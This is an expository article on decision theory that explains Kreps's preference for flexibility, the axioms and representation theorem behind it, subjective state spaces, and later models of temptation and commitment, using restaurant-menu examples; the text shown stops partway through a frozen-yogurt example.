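# Kreps's preference for flexibility: why an agent may value a larger menu

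## Choosing a menu now and an option later

In decision theory, preference for flexibility is a pattern in two-stage choice. A person who picks a set of options today, and will take exactly one of them later, may prefer the whole set to every smaller set inside it. David Kreps (1979) gave the topic its current form in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. In his example, a diner chooses a restaurant today but chooses a meal only at the table, so today's choice is between lists of meals. More important decisions have the same structure. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*, mention how much to save, which determines what one can afford later, and which career to enter, which may determine where one can live.

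The meals are the options. A menu is any non-empty set of options from which the diner will later choose one; Kreps also calls it an opportunity set. Steak and chicken give three menus, {steak}, {chicken} and {steak, chicken}, and three meals give seven. The theory uses as evidence only the diner's ranking of these menus when she books, not what she later orders.

The diner weakly prefers menu A to menu B, written A ≿ B, when she finds A at least as good as B. If A ≿ B holds and B ≿ A does not, she strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, she is indifferent, written A ~ B. The theory assumes that she can compare any two menus and that her comparisons are transitive, so if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. The combined menu A ∪ B contains every option on either menu.

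### The standard rule

Under the standard rule in economics, a menu is worth as much as its best option, judged by one known ranking, because that is the option the agent will choose. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique give the example of a shopper who wants a particular camera, a Canon 5D Mark III, and considers all shops that stock it equally good. They use Kreps's term for such a person, "strategically rational".

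The rule has a test that mentions only menus:

If A ≿ B, then A ~ A ∪ B.

If A is at least as good as B, the best meal on A is at least as good as the best meal on B, so it is still the best when the two menus are combined. Conversely, suppose a diner passes the test for every pair of menus. Let x be the top meal on some menu, according to her ranking of the one-meal menus. Then {x} ≿ {y} for any other meal y on the menu, so {x} ~ {x, y}. This makes {x, y} at least as good as {z} for a third meal z, so adding z changes nothing either. Adding the remaining meals one at a time in the same way shows that the whole menu is exactly as good as {x}.

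Now take a diner with this ranking:

{steak, chicken} ≻ {steak} ≻ {chicken}.

It is reasonable for her to want the kitchen to have both meals, since she expects to want steak but thinks she might want chicken when the evening comes. She finds {steak} at least as good as {chicken}, so the rule requires her to be indifferent between {steak} and {steak, chicken}, but she prefers {steak, chicken}. No ranking of the two meals can fit her preferences to the rule, because the combined menu would have to tie with the menu containing only the higher-ranked meal, and she prefers the combined menu to either meal alone.

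An agent has a strict preference for flexibility if they rank the union of two menus strictly above each of the two. Ranking a larger menu above one smaller menu is not enough. A diner who ranks {steak, chicken} above {chicken} may simply like steak better, which is consistent with the standard rule.

In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Dean and McNeill (2014) looked for the strict pattern among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers added pairs of three-digit numbers, and the menus were pay contracts. A Low contract had a low target and low pay, a High contract had a high target and high pay, and a Flex contract offered both. One contract with two targets paid $0.20 for 20 correct sums in 15 minutes and $0.40 for 50. Of the subjects who avoided plainly inferior choices, 35% would pay to have Flex instead of Low and also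 to have it instead of High in the baseline version, and 48% would do so on at least some terms. Nearly half of all subjects failed that screening, but including them raises the baseline figure to 43%.

Someone can violate the standard rule even if she knows what she will like. Barberà and Grodal (2026), in *Preference for Flexibility and the Opportunities of Choice*, study an agent whose tastes are fixed but who assigns probabilities to which options will still be available at the later choice. Suppose the diner values steak at 10, chicken at 6 and going hungry at 0, and thinks the kitchen runs out of steak one night in ten but never runs out of chicken. Then {steak} is worth 9, {chicken} is worth 6 and {steak, chicken} is worth 9.6, which is the ranking above. So the claim that no known ranking of meals explains her choice assumes that everything on the menu today will still be available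 later.

### Monotonicity and ordinal submodularity

Kreps gave up the standard rule and kept two conditions that follow from it. Monotonicity is the axiom that a menu is at least as good as each of its subsets:

If B ⊆ A, then A ≿ B.

Kreps's abstract uses the phrase "preference for flexibility" for this weak condition, which even the camera shopper satisfies. The argument for it is that an agent can ignore an unwanted option. Ergin and Sarver (2010) argue in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation* that a long menu need not make people overthink, because a person who decides how much to think can also leave the extra items out of her thinking. They allow that regret or temptation could lead someone to prefer the smaller menu, which would be a preference for commitment. In Dean and McNeill's experiment, 94% of subjects never strictly preferred a smaller menu, although a worker afraid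 of slacking had some reason to want only the High contract.

Ordinal submodularity concerns options that add nothing:

If A ~ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C for every menu C.

In words, if adding some options to a menu is worth nothing, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first is worth nothing too. If the diner is indifferent between {steak} and {steak, chicken}, she must also be indifferent between {steak, fish} and {steak, fish, chicken}. Kreps's reason is that chicken improves a menu only if, in some mood, the diner would rather have it than anything else on the menu. If chicken adds nothing to {steak}, she doesn't prefer it to steak in any mood. Adding fish to the menu doesn't make chicken worth having, since steak is still available and she likes it at least as much as chicken in every mood.

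The converse of Kreps's axiom need not hold. Chicken may add value to a menu of steak but none to a menu of steak and turkey. A numerical value for menus is submodular if the gain from adding given options never grows as the menu grows. Kreps's axiom requires this only when the gain is zero to begin with. That condition can be stated with only a ranking of menus, which is why this form of submodularity is called "ordinal".

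Monotonicity does not imply ordinal submodularity. Suppose there are three options a, b and c, every menu of one or two options has value 1, and the full menu has value 2. No menu is worth less than any of its subsets, so monotonicity holds. But ordinal submodularity fails for A = {a}, B = {b} and C = {c}, because adding b to {a} leaves the value at 1, while adding b to {a, c} raises it from 1 to 2.

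### Who might rank menus that way

Such a ranking may be reasonable, because a person may value a complete set of options. For example, a voter may not much mind which of three parties wins but still hold that a ballot is free only if all three are on it. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) points out that welfare theorists take a similar view of menus, treating them as sets of rights or freedoms that are valuable in themselves.

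The voter example only slightly weakens Kreps's reasoning, because the voter places the extra value on the list itself, not on anything they will choose from it. Ordinal submodularity is meant to describe people who want options in order to use them, but other people can satisfy it too. Someone who ranks menus only by counting the options satisfies both axioms. For this person every new option makes a menu better, so the premise of ordinal submodularity, that adding certain options leaves a menu no better, holds only when those options were already on the menu, and the conclusion then follows trivially.

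A harder case stays inside the restaurant. Suppose that finding out what one wants takes effort. Ergin and Sarver (2005), in an early draft of *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, give an example with three options, which may as well be meals. The diner will be in one of three equally likely moods, and the meals are worth this much to her:

| | Mood 1 | Mood 2 | Mood 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
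| Steak | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Chicken | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Fish | 0 | 0 | 2 |

She values a menu by adding up what she gets in each mood and subtracting for the effort of thinking. She subtracts nothing if she orders without working out her mood, 3 if she tells one mood apart from the other two, and 4 if she tells all three apart.

With {steak} she gets 5. With {steak, fish} she could learn whether she is in the mood for fish, but learning this subtracts 3 from her payoff and leaves her with 5 + 2 − 3 = 4. She therefore orders steak without learning her mood and still gets 5, so fish adds nothing. With {steak, chicken}, learning her mood is worthwhile and gives her 5 + 5 − 3 = 7. If fish is added to that menu, telling all three moods apart subtracts 4 and gives her 5 + 5 + 2 − 4 = 8. Fish now adds 1, which violates ordinal submodularity.

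This diner eats one meal and cares only about the meal and the trouble of choosing it. Kreps's argument fails for her because it requires that she learn her tastes without effort. In one mood she would prefer fish to steak, but when those are the only two meals on the menu, finding out whether she is in that mood isn't worth the trouble.

Pessimism can have the same effect. A person choosing among menus of a, b and c might not know which option she will want most later. She gets 2 from the option she wants most and 1 from either of the others, and she values each menu by what she would get in the worst mood for that menu. A menu with an option missing is worth 1 to her, because she might want the missing option most. The full menu is worth 2. These values match those in the three-option counterexample, even though she has no interest in complete sets as such.

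Gorno and Natenzon (2018), in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that any numerical values that fit a monotonic ranking could be those of a pessimist of this kind. Haluk Ergin showed in 2003 that, for a finite set of options, every monotonic ranking also fits a person for whom thinking takes effort, as Ergin and Sarver report. We can therefore infer very little from monotonicity alone about why someone wants a larger menu. Ordinal submodularity narrows the possibilities by excluding some people whom it would be hard to call irrational. It is best read as describing a person who will learn her tastes without effort and who gives weight to every mood she might be in, not only the worst.

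### Koopmans, Goldman and the formula

Tjalling Koopmans, an economist who worked on long-run growth, wrote about the idea before the axioms existed, in a 1964 chapter called "On Flexibility of Future Preferences". In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he described this work as an attempt to express a present preference for flexibility in one's future preferences, and left open whether the idea would prove workable. In the discussion at the same meeting, he spoke of a decision maker who gives up immediate satisfaction "to leave open more doors in the future". Such a person might build equipment that suits many kinds of production, even though other equipment would be more economical if they already knew what they would produce. Koopmans said his speculations "did not carry very far", and he thought the idea difficult to formalize.

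Work on the demand for money produced a usable formula. Someone unsure of her future wants has a reason to hold money, because she can exchange it for almost anything at short notice. *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Jones and Ostroy, 1984) counts flexibility as an important factor in decisions to hold liquid assets and to delay irreversible investments. Before Kreps, Steven Goldman had modelled an investor with random preferences, and *On Random Preferences, Future Flexibility and the Demand for Illiquid Assets (Revised)* extends that model to two assets besides money. Goldman's formula finds the value of the best available option under each taste the person may turn out to have, then adds up these values, weighted by how likely each taste is.

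Goldman assumed that a person's tastes are random and worked out what that person would hold. Kreps started with only a ranking of menus and proved that if the ranking satisfies monotonicity and ordinal submodularity, a formula of this kind can represent it.

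## Kreps's theorem and the meaning of its states

Kreps's theorem concerns a finite set of options and a complete, transitive ranking of the menus that one can make from them. The ranking satisfies monotonicity and ordinal submodularity exactly when there is a finite set S, and a utility U(z, s) for each option z and each s in S, such that better menus have higher values of

V(A) = Σₛ max { U(z, s) : z ∈ A },

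where the sum runs over every s in S. Each s is a subjective state, a possible future ranking of the options that the theorist infers from choices among menus. For the diner, a state is a mood. Like Goldman's formula, this one adds up the value of the best meal in each mood, but the probabilities are now part of the utilities. A formula of this kind is an additive representation.

Kreps's example is a diner for whom steak will be best with probability 0.9 and chicken with probability 0.1. If the right meal is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0, multiplying by the probabilities gives these utilities:

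| | Steak mood | Chicken mood |
|---|---|---|
| Steak | 0.9 | 0 |
| Chicken | 0 | 0.1 |

So {steak} is worth 0.9, {chicken} is worth 0.1 and {steak, chicken} is worth 1.

Any ranking that fits the formula satisfies both axioms, for the same reasons they seemed plausible for the diner. Extra meals never make a menu worse, because she can ignore the ones she doesn't want. If adding B to A leaves the total unchanged, B offers nothing better than A in any mood, so adding B to a longer menu that includes A also leaves the total unchanged.

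### Building the states from the ranking

The converse is harder because the states must be constructed from the ranking. Menu A dominates menu B if A ~ A ∪ B, meaning that adding B to A is worth nothing. If A dominates both B and C, then A ~ A ∪ C, and ordinal submodularity gives A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C, so A also dominates B ∪ C. Every menu A therefore has a largest menu that it dominates, which Kreps writes f(A). It contains A and everything that would add nothing to A. If turkey adds nothing to {steak} but chicken adds something, f({steak}) is {steak, turkey}.

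The menu f(A) always contains A, it never shrinks when A grows, and applying f a second time changes nothing. These properties make f a closure operator. *Closure and preferences* (Chambers, Miller and Yenmez, 2020) showed that, under a few mild conditions, a preference satisfies Kreps's axiom exactly when comparing two menus amounts to comparing their closures. This holds even for people who cannot compare every pair of menus.

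Kreps uses as states the menus s for which f(s) = s. In state s, every option on s has the same negative utility, called the weight of s, and every other option has utility 0. One can think of s as a mood in which everything on s disappoints. The maximum utility on a menu A in state s is negative only if all of A's options are on s, since any other option would raise it to 0. V(A) is therefore the sum of the weights of all the states that contain A.

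We still have to choose the weights. A and f(A) lie inside exactly the same states, so the formula makes them equally good, as it should, and the weights only need to rank the states correctly. We assign them in order down the ranking, starting with the full menu, which is the best one. Any state that strictly contains s ranks strictly above s, because otherwise s would dominate it, so it already has its weight when we reach s. We then give s a negative weight that brings its total below the total of everything ranked higher, and give states that tie with s the same total. We can always make this total low enough, because only the order of the totals matters.

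For the diner who ranks {steak, chicken} ≻ {steak} ≻ {chicken}, all three menus are states, since neither meal makes the other worthless. The full menu gets a weight of −1. {steak} is a subset of both the full menu and itself, so a weight of −1 brings its total to −2. {chicken} is likewise a subset of the full menu and itself, so it needs a weight of −2 to reach a total of −3.

| State | Utility of steak | Utility of chicken |
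|---|---|---|
| {steak, chicken} | −1 | −1 |
| {steak} | −1 | 0 |
| {chicken} | 0 | −2 |

The menus are worth −1, −2 and −3, in the right order. The first state does not affect the ranking, because both meals have the same utility in it. The second is the chicken mood and the third is the steak mood. Getting the right meal matters twice as much in the steak mood as in the chicken mood here, and nine times as much in Kreps's example, yet both tables fit the same ranking. So would any other table with these two moods in which the steak mood counts for more. The 0.9 in the story about the diner therefore cannot be recovered from her ranking.

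With infinitely many options, the construction can fail because there may be no next menu to move down to. The two axioms then also allow rankings too fine for any numerical formula to represent, such as ranking bundles by the amount of one good and using a second good only to break ties.

### Two sets of states for one ranking

The moods themselves can differ too. Suppose someone ranks the menus of three options, b1, b2 and b3, purely by their size. Here are two sets of states that fit:

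| | s1 | s2 | s3 | t1 | t2 | t3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| b2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| b3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With s1, s2 and s3, menus of one, two and three options are worth 1, 2 and 3. With t1, t2 and t3, they are worth 6, 8 and 9. The first set describes a person who wants one particular option in each mood and is indifferent between the other two. The second set describes a different person, who always has a second choice. Using all six states together also reproduces the ranking.

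Choosing the shortest list of states does not decide between the two sets, because both have three states, which is the minimum. Removing any option from the full menu makes it worse, so each of the three options must be the outright favourite in some state. Kreps's construction would use seven states, one for each menu. *Closure operators* (2022) gives a general method for finding the smallest number of future rankings that can explain which additions are worthless. The method takes the menus with f(A) = A and discards each one that is the overlap of others. The smallest number of rankings is the size of the largest group of remaining menus in which none contains another. In this example, that group consists of the three two-option menus. The method gives the number of rankings, but the set of rankings may not be unique.

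Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) explain in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* why this is a problem for anyone who wants to use the theory. One analyst could use three states to describe the person who ranks menus by size, and another could use six, including the same three, without disagreeing about any choice she makes. So the number of states doesn't show how uncertain she is about the future, although it would be natural to interpret it that way.

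### Fixing the states with lotteries

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solved this problem by also using the agent's ranking of menus that contain lotteries. They assume that every future ranking obeys expected utility, so a lottery's value is the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.

If a menu offers b1 or an even lottery on b2 and b3, adding an even lottery on b1 and b3 leaves its value at 2 with the first set of states. With the second set, the addition raises the menu's value from 7.5 to 8, because in state t3 both original items are worth 2 and the new lottery is worth 2.5. Two people who would make the same choices among all menus of plain options can therefore choose differently when menus include lotteries.

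In general, if there are finitely many states and each one matters to some choice, only one set of expected-utility rankings can fit. With three prizes, the possible lotteries form a triangle, and each future ranking's indifference curves are straight lines across it. Suppose one set of states includes a ranking r that another set lacks. A menu can be drawn as a polygon with one side along an indifference line of each ranking in either set. Extending the polygon past r's side improves the best available lottery according to r but no other ranking. An agent whose set lacks r is indifferent to every such extension, while one whose set includes r must sometimes care, so the two sets cannot describe the same preferences.

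It now makes sense to compare two people's uncertainty. If every addition to a menu that matters to one person also matters to a second, the second person's states include all of the first's. The sum in the formula also now adds a restriction. Kreps had found that, with plain options, any rule that increases with the utility in every state fits exactly the same rankings as a sum does. With lotteries, a sum requires an independence axiom, under which an agent who prefers menu A to menu B must also prefer a mixture of A with any third menu to the same mixture of B with that menu.

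In a corrigendum under the same title, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) repaired two of the results about when such formulas exist. Jacob Sagi had supplied a counterexample to one of them, a person who multiplies the best utilities in two moods instead of adding them. The original axioms allow this person, but when the utility in one mood is zero, an improvement in the other does not raise the product. The result about sums needed a stronger continuity axiom, except for people who satisfy monotonicity, as in Kreps's case. The corrections do not affect the uniqueness of the states.

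That uniqueness depends heavily on assuming expected utility. As Dekel and colleagues note in a footnote to the 2001 paper, a person may be certain of her future ranking of lotteries while that ranking violates expected utility. Their formula can then require several states for her, although she has no uncertainty about her tastes.

A different assumption also leads to different states. Klaus Nehring, whose work the 1998 survey describes, considers lotteries that have menus as prizes and allows only two levels of utility in each state, so an option is either acceptable or not. The state t1, with utilities 3, 2 and 1, would then become two states, one in which only b1 is acceptable and one in which both b1 and b2 are. The second person in the table would have six moods instead of three. Each method gives unique states under its own restriction, but we cannot tell from the ranking of menus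 which restriction is true of the person.

### How likely a mood is and how much it matters

Even with lotteries, we cannot infer the probabilities of an agent's moods from how she values menus. Kreps's diner has a steak mood with probability 0.9, a chicken mood with probability 0.1, and a utility of 1 from the right meal in each. A second diner's moods are equally likely, but she gets 1.8 from steak in the steak mood and only 0.2 from chicken in the chicken mood. Multiplying probability by utility gives 0.9 and 0.1 for both diners, so they value every menu alike, including every menu of lotteries. Lotteries let us infer the ratio of 9 to 1, but not whether chicken counts for little because the diner will seldom want it or because she will never want it much.

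Kreps's states exist to let tastes change, so we can't infer their probabilities from choices in the usual way, by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. Dekel and colleagues suggested bringing in money. Suppose an extra dollar is worth the same to the diner in every mood, and that adding chicken to {steak} stops having any value to her once chicken costs two dollars more than steak. Then in the chicken mood she values chicken two dollars more than steak. If she would pay 20 cents today to have chicken on the menu at no extra charge, she must think the chicken mood has a probability of 0.1.

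In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, David Ahn and Todd Sarver (2013), whose theory Dean and McNeill's experiment later tested, combine a person's ranking of menus with the frequency of each later choice from each menu. The frequencies show how likely each mood is, but not how much it matters compared with another mood. The ranking shows only the product of likelihood and importance, so both kinds of data are needed to separate probability from utility. If the diner orders chicken on one evening in ten when both meals are available, the right meal matters equally in both moods. If she orders it on half of the evenings, the steak mood matters nine times as much.

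One set of moods, probabilities and utilities can explain both kinds of data if the person meets two conditions. First, if adding an option makes a menu strictly better, she must sometimes choose that option from the enlarged menu. Second, if she sometimes chooses an option, adding it must make the menu strictly better. The second condition needs an exception for ties, since someone may pick one of two identical meals by tossing a coin. Ahn and Sarver exclude ties by applying this condition only to options she would still sometimes choose after any small change to the option or the rest of the menu.

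The separation also relies on her forecasting her own moods correctly. Suppose a diner expects to be in a chicken mood one evening in ten, cares equally about getting the right meal in either mood, and in fact wants and orders chicken half the time. She values menus like Kreps's diner and meets both conditions. Ahn and Sarver's formula gives her a correct forecast of 0.5 and a weak taste for chicken, but her actual forecast is 0.1 and her taste for chicken is strong. They describe choosing probabilities to match observed behaviour as a normalization, and argue that it has a better basis than assuming equal utilities across states. That seems right, but it means that their data cannot be used to test whether she forecasts the frequencies correctly.

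### What the states might be

Kreps claimed only that the agent behaves as if uncertain about future tastes. Barberà and Grodal's diner, who wants chicken on the menu in case the steak runs out, shows why he was right to be cautious. She ranks the three menus as Kreps's diner does, so the formula fits her too, and it includes a state in which she prefers chicken to steak, although she never will.

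A person may also expect to learn something about the world while her tastes stay the same. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, describe a physician whose patient is equally likely to be one of two types. An established treatment is worth 10 for the first type and 1 for the second, and a standard treatment is worth 5 and 6. Before any diagnostic report, each treatment is worth 5.5 on average. The report will raise the probability of one type or the other to 0.6, and the physician can then choose the treatment that suits it. Having both treatments available is therefore worth 6 on average, leaving out the fear of later criticism that Cheung and Wang go on to study. The two states are the two possible reports, and she wants the same thing for her patient in both.

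Every set of states that fits a person's ranking of menus gives the same prediction about which menu she will choose, so it doesn't matter for prediction which of these accounts is true. But someone who wants help choosing a menu may have no settled ranking yet, and states derived from a hasty ranking would only reproduce its mistakes. She would do better to work in Goldman's direction, by listing the tastes and circumstances she thinks possible, judging how likely each is, and calculating what each menu is worth.

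She may be unable to make that list. Kreps (1992), in *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies*, reinterpreted his theorem with such people in mind. He proposed that how much flexibility a person wants to keep would reveal "a self-aware inability to predict all future contingencies". For example, two firms signing a long contract leave some decisions open because they know that things they have not thought of will happen. Dekel and colleagues stress in their survey that this awareness differs from giving an event a probability of zero. Someone who was sure that nothing else could happen would see no disadvantage in settling everything now.

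But the formula gives such a person a complete list of the ways she might come to feel about her options. If she has that list in mind, Dekel and colleagues ask in the 2001 paper, "do we really have unforeseen contingencies?" They leave the question open. She may foresee every way she might feel without foreseeing what would make her feel that way, in which case little that matters to her decision is unforeseen. Or the list may be only the theorist's device for summarizing her behaviour, and then the states are no evidence about what she has in mind. Sagi, in *What Is an 'Endogenous State Space'?*, adds that her eventual ranking of the options need not match any of the inferred states.

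The choice between these readings affects the theory of contracts. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that if both parties know every possible payoff, a well-designed contract can make up for their inability to describe the events behind those payoffs. Their argument depends on the parties actually knowing the possible payoffs, and Dekel and colleagues doubt that it works for people who merely behave as if they did.

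Later choices offer some evidence about what a person failed to foresee. If she meets only the first of Ahn and Sarver's conditions, she sometimes orders a meal that she had seen no point in having on the menu. Their formula then includes extra moods that she overlooked when she chose the restaurant. These moods are unforeseen in a stronger sense than Kreps had in mind. His cautious agent wants a larger menu because she knows that she is missing something, whereas an agent who has overlooked a mood places no value on the options it would make her want. Ahn and Sarver acknowledge the practical difficulty that she will know about the mood once it has arrived, and her ranking of menus may then change.

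The ranking by size could also come from someone who values having a choice for its own sake, like the voter who wants all three parties on the ballot. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) derive the same ranking from this view in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. They assume that all menus with a single option offer equal freedom, that two options offer more freedom than one, and that adding the same new option to two menus does not change which offers more. Then {a, b} must offer as much freedom as {c, d}, because replacing a with c, or b with d, makes no difference. The same argument extends to larger menus, so only the number of options matters. Pattanaik and Xu call this principle naive. Foster (2010) observes in *Notes on Effective Freedom* that it gives every option the same intrinsic value, while the standard rule gives no value to any option that the agent does not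 choose.

A ranking of menus without lotteries cannot distinguish a person who counts options from one with three possible moods, but lotteries can help here too. Adding a coin toss between b1 and b2 to a menu of those two gives the person who counts options a third, so they should value the menu more. An expected-utility maximizer would not prefer the toss to both b1 and b2 in any mood, so adding it should make no difference to them. For this reason, Dekel and colleagues include indifference to such additions among their axioms.

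Later choices also bear on the question. A diner who pays to have chicken on the menu but never orders it violates the first of Ahn and Sarver's conditions, and they suggest that she may have "a pure preference for freedom of choice". No record of her dinners, however long, could establish this, because she might be keeping chicken available for a mood she has not yet been in.

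## Wanting fewer options: temptation and commitment

Monotonicity rules out a preference for commitment, such as that of a diner who books a vegetarian restaurant so that she cannot order a burger. Well before Kreps wrote, Strotz (1955) explained this kind of preference in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showing that someone who can foresee exactly how her tastes will change may want to restrict her later choices.

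The change comes from the way she discounts the future. Suppose she gives a pleasure a weight of 1 if it comes today, 0.5 if it comes tomorrow and 0.4 if it comes the day after. Today she would rather have a pleasure of 15 the day after tomorrow than a pleasure of 10 tomorrow, because 15 × 0.4 = 6 and 10 × 0.5 = 5. By tomorrow the smaller pleasure is immediate and counts as 10, while the larger counts as only 7.5, so she no longer wants to wait, even though she has learned nothing new. Strotz proved that a person is sure to stick to her plans only if each further day of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion.

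Someone who foresees the conflict can respond in two ways. One is precommitment, which means removing options in advance so that her later self cannot choose them. Strotz had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although being paid sooner would have earned him interest. The other, which he called consistent planning, is to choose the best plan among those she will actually carry out. He thought precommitment would be much more common if people were sure of their future tastes and opportunities.

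Some people whose preferences change over time do not want to commit themselves in advance. Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, describe an experiment by Casari in which 65% of subjects chose $100 soon over $110 later, but preferred the $110 when both dates were further off. Of these subjects, 61.5% chose to commit to the later payment when doing so was free, and 17.9% when it cost $2.

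In terms of menus, Strotz's diner uses her later ranking to predict what she will order and her present ranking to value it. If she will order the burger whenever she can, then

{vegetarian} ≻ {vegetarian, burger} ~ {burger}.

### Resisting at a cost

Other people would order the vegetarian meal even with a burger on the menu, and would still rather not have the burger there. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, built a theory that includes them. Their example is a person who prefers a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning, but knows that she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. If she expects to resist, she ranks the menus

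{vegetarian} ≻ {vegetarian, burger} ≻ {burger}.

She ranks the menu with both meals below the vegetarian-only menu because the burger tempts her, but above the burger-only menu because she expects to eat the vegetarian meal.

The menus in this theory can contain lotteries, and the ranking has to satisfy four axioms. Three are familiar from the previous section: the ranking is complete and transitive, it is continuous, and it satisfies independence. The new one is set betweenness:

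If A ≿ B, then A ≿ A ∪ B ≿ B.

Gul and Pesendorfer defend set betweenness by assuming that an option the agent does not choose can only harm her, and that only the most tempting option on the menu does so. Suppose she would choose something on A from the combined menu. Then A alone is at least as good as the combined menu, because it offers the same choice with no more temptation. If the most tempting option is on B, the combined menu is at least as good as B, because she could choose what she would have chosen from B and face the same temptation. If it is on A, adding B changes nothing. The combined menu therefore ranks between A and B, or ties with one of them.

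A ranking satisfies the four axioms exactly when there are two expected-utility functions, u and v, such that better menus have higher values of

U(A) = max { u(x) + v(x) : x ∈ A } − max { v(y) : y ∈ A }.

The function u gives her commitment ranking, which is how she ranks options when each is alone on its menu, and v gives her temptation ranking. If she chooses x, she gets u(x) minus a self-control cost, which is the amount by which v of the most tempting option on the menu exceeds v(x). Her best compromise is the option with the highest u + v, and Gul and Pesendorfer assume she chooses it at lunchtime.

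Let u be 10 for the vegetarian meal and 4 for the burger, and let v be 0 for the vegetarian meal. The rest depends on how tempting the burger is:

| v of the burger | {vegetarian} | {vegetarian, burger} | {burger} | Choice from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 | Vegetarian |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 4 | Vegetarian |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | Burger |

When v is 3, u + v is 10 for the vegetarian meal and 7 for the burger, so she resists, and the self-control cost of 3 reduces the value of the joint menu to 7. When v is 8, u + v is still 10 for the vegetarian meal but 12 for the burger, so she gives in. The joint menu is then worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as the burger alone. She switches at v = 6, the difference in u between the two meals. Beyond that point, a stronger craving doesn't lower the menu's value further, because she bears no self-control cost when she eats the most tempting item.

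Lotteries make it possible to measure v. In the case where she resists the burger, we can replace it with a lottery that nearly always gives the burger but occasionally gives a dessert. As long as she still chooses the vegetarian meal, the value of the menu changes only if the lottery is more or less tempting than the burger. The size of the change, divided by the probability of the dessert, measures how much more or less tempting the dessert is than the burger.

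### What separates this from Strotz

When v is 8, she ranks the three menus as Strotz's diner does. If we multiply v by larger and larger numbers, resisting becomes so hard that she always gives in, and in the limit she follows Strotz's rule. That rule satisfies set betweenness but only a weaker continuity axiom. For example, if the burger is slightly less tempting than the vegetarian meal, the joint menu is worth 10 to Strotz's diner, but if the burger is slightly more tempting, the menu's value falls to 4.

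The two accounts also differ on who gains from commitment. In Strotz's account, the diner's preferences change between morning and lunchtime, so removing the burger helps the morning diner and harms the lunchtime one. He wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and thought that consumer sovereignty had no meaning in such a case. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences throughout, because she ranks each meal together with the menu it came from, so removing the burger makes her unambiguously better off.

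This is an advance for people who resist temptation, because Strotz's diner, who is certain of what she will do, would give up nothing to avoid a temptation she would resist. It is less clear that it settles anything about people who give in, since Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that the two accounts imply the same behaviour for them. The conclusion that such a person is better off without the burger therefore depends on how we describe her preferences, and none of her choices could show which description is right.

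### Where Kreps and Gul and Pesendorfer agree

Monotonicity and set betweenness together give the standard rule. Suppose A ≿ B:

Set betweenness gives A ≿ A ∪ B, and monotonicity gives A ∪ B ≿ A.
Therefore A ~ A ∪ B.

The standard rule also implies both axioms, so only people who care about neither flexibility nor commitment fit both theories. Kreps's diner violates set betweenness by ranking {steak, chicken} above each meal alone, and the diner who wants the burger off the menu violates monotonicity.

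A person could easily want both things. The general formula that Dekel and colleagues developed in 2001 has room for her. With finitely many states, as in Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, it is

V(A) = Σᵢ max { wᵢ(x) : x ∈ A } − Σⱼ max { vⱼ(x) : x ∈ A }.

Increasing the utility of the best option raises the menu's value in each positive state, w, and lowers it in each negative state, v. All of Kreps's states are positive. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula has one positive state, u + v, and one negative state, v. The general formula can have any number of each, and it requires no axiom about whether larger menus are better or worse.

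Here is a diner with two positive states and one negative state:

| | Steak mood | Chicken mood | Negative state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Burger | 2 | 2 | 3 |

For her, {steak} is worth 8, {chicken} is worth 7 and {steak, chicken} is worth 11. Adding the burger to the larger menu lowers its value to 8. She wants the choice between steak and chicken, which violates set betweenness, and she wants the burger gone, which violates monotonicity.

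The signs of the states are meaningful only because the menus include lotteries. Dekel and colleagues give an example with plain options in which two formulas fit the same ranking, but a state that is positive in one is negative in the other.

### Two snacks and a frozen yogurt

Set betweenness allows only one temptation to matter at a time. In the 2009 paper, Dekel and colleagues object with the example of a dieter who would like to commit herself to broccoli. Chocolate cake on the menu makes things worse, and so do potato chips, but having both is worse still:

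{broccoli} ≻ {broccoli, cake} ~ {broccoli, chips} ≻ {broccoli, cake, chips}.

The last menu is the union of the two before it and ranks below both, which set betweenness forbids.

She might rank the menus this way because she does not know what she will crave. Suppose broccoli is worth 3 to her and each snack is worth 0. She is equally likely to crave something sweet or something salty, and she gives in if the snack she craves is available. If the menu has only broccoli and cake, she gives in half the time, so the menu is worth 1.5. If it has broccoli and both snacks, she always gives in, so it is worth 0. Alternatively, she might feel both temptations at once and find two harder to resist than one, even if she always eats the broccoli.

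Gul and Pesendorfer had already noted that temptation might accumulate as a menu grows, or might be random, and they excluded both cases to keep their theory close to the standard one. That was a sensible way to begin, but it makes set betweenness a poor definition of temptation, because it excludes the dieter, whom the two snacks tempt in the ordinary sense of the word.

Uncertainty about temptation can also make an unhealthy option useful. In another of Dekel and colleagues' examples, the dieter's options are these:

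| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 6 | 0 |
| Ice cream | 0 | 8 |
| Frozen yogurt | 4 | 6 |

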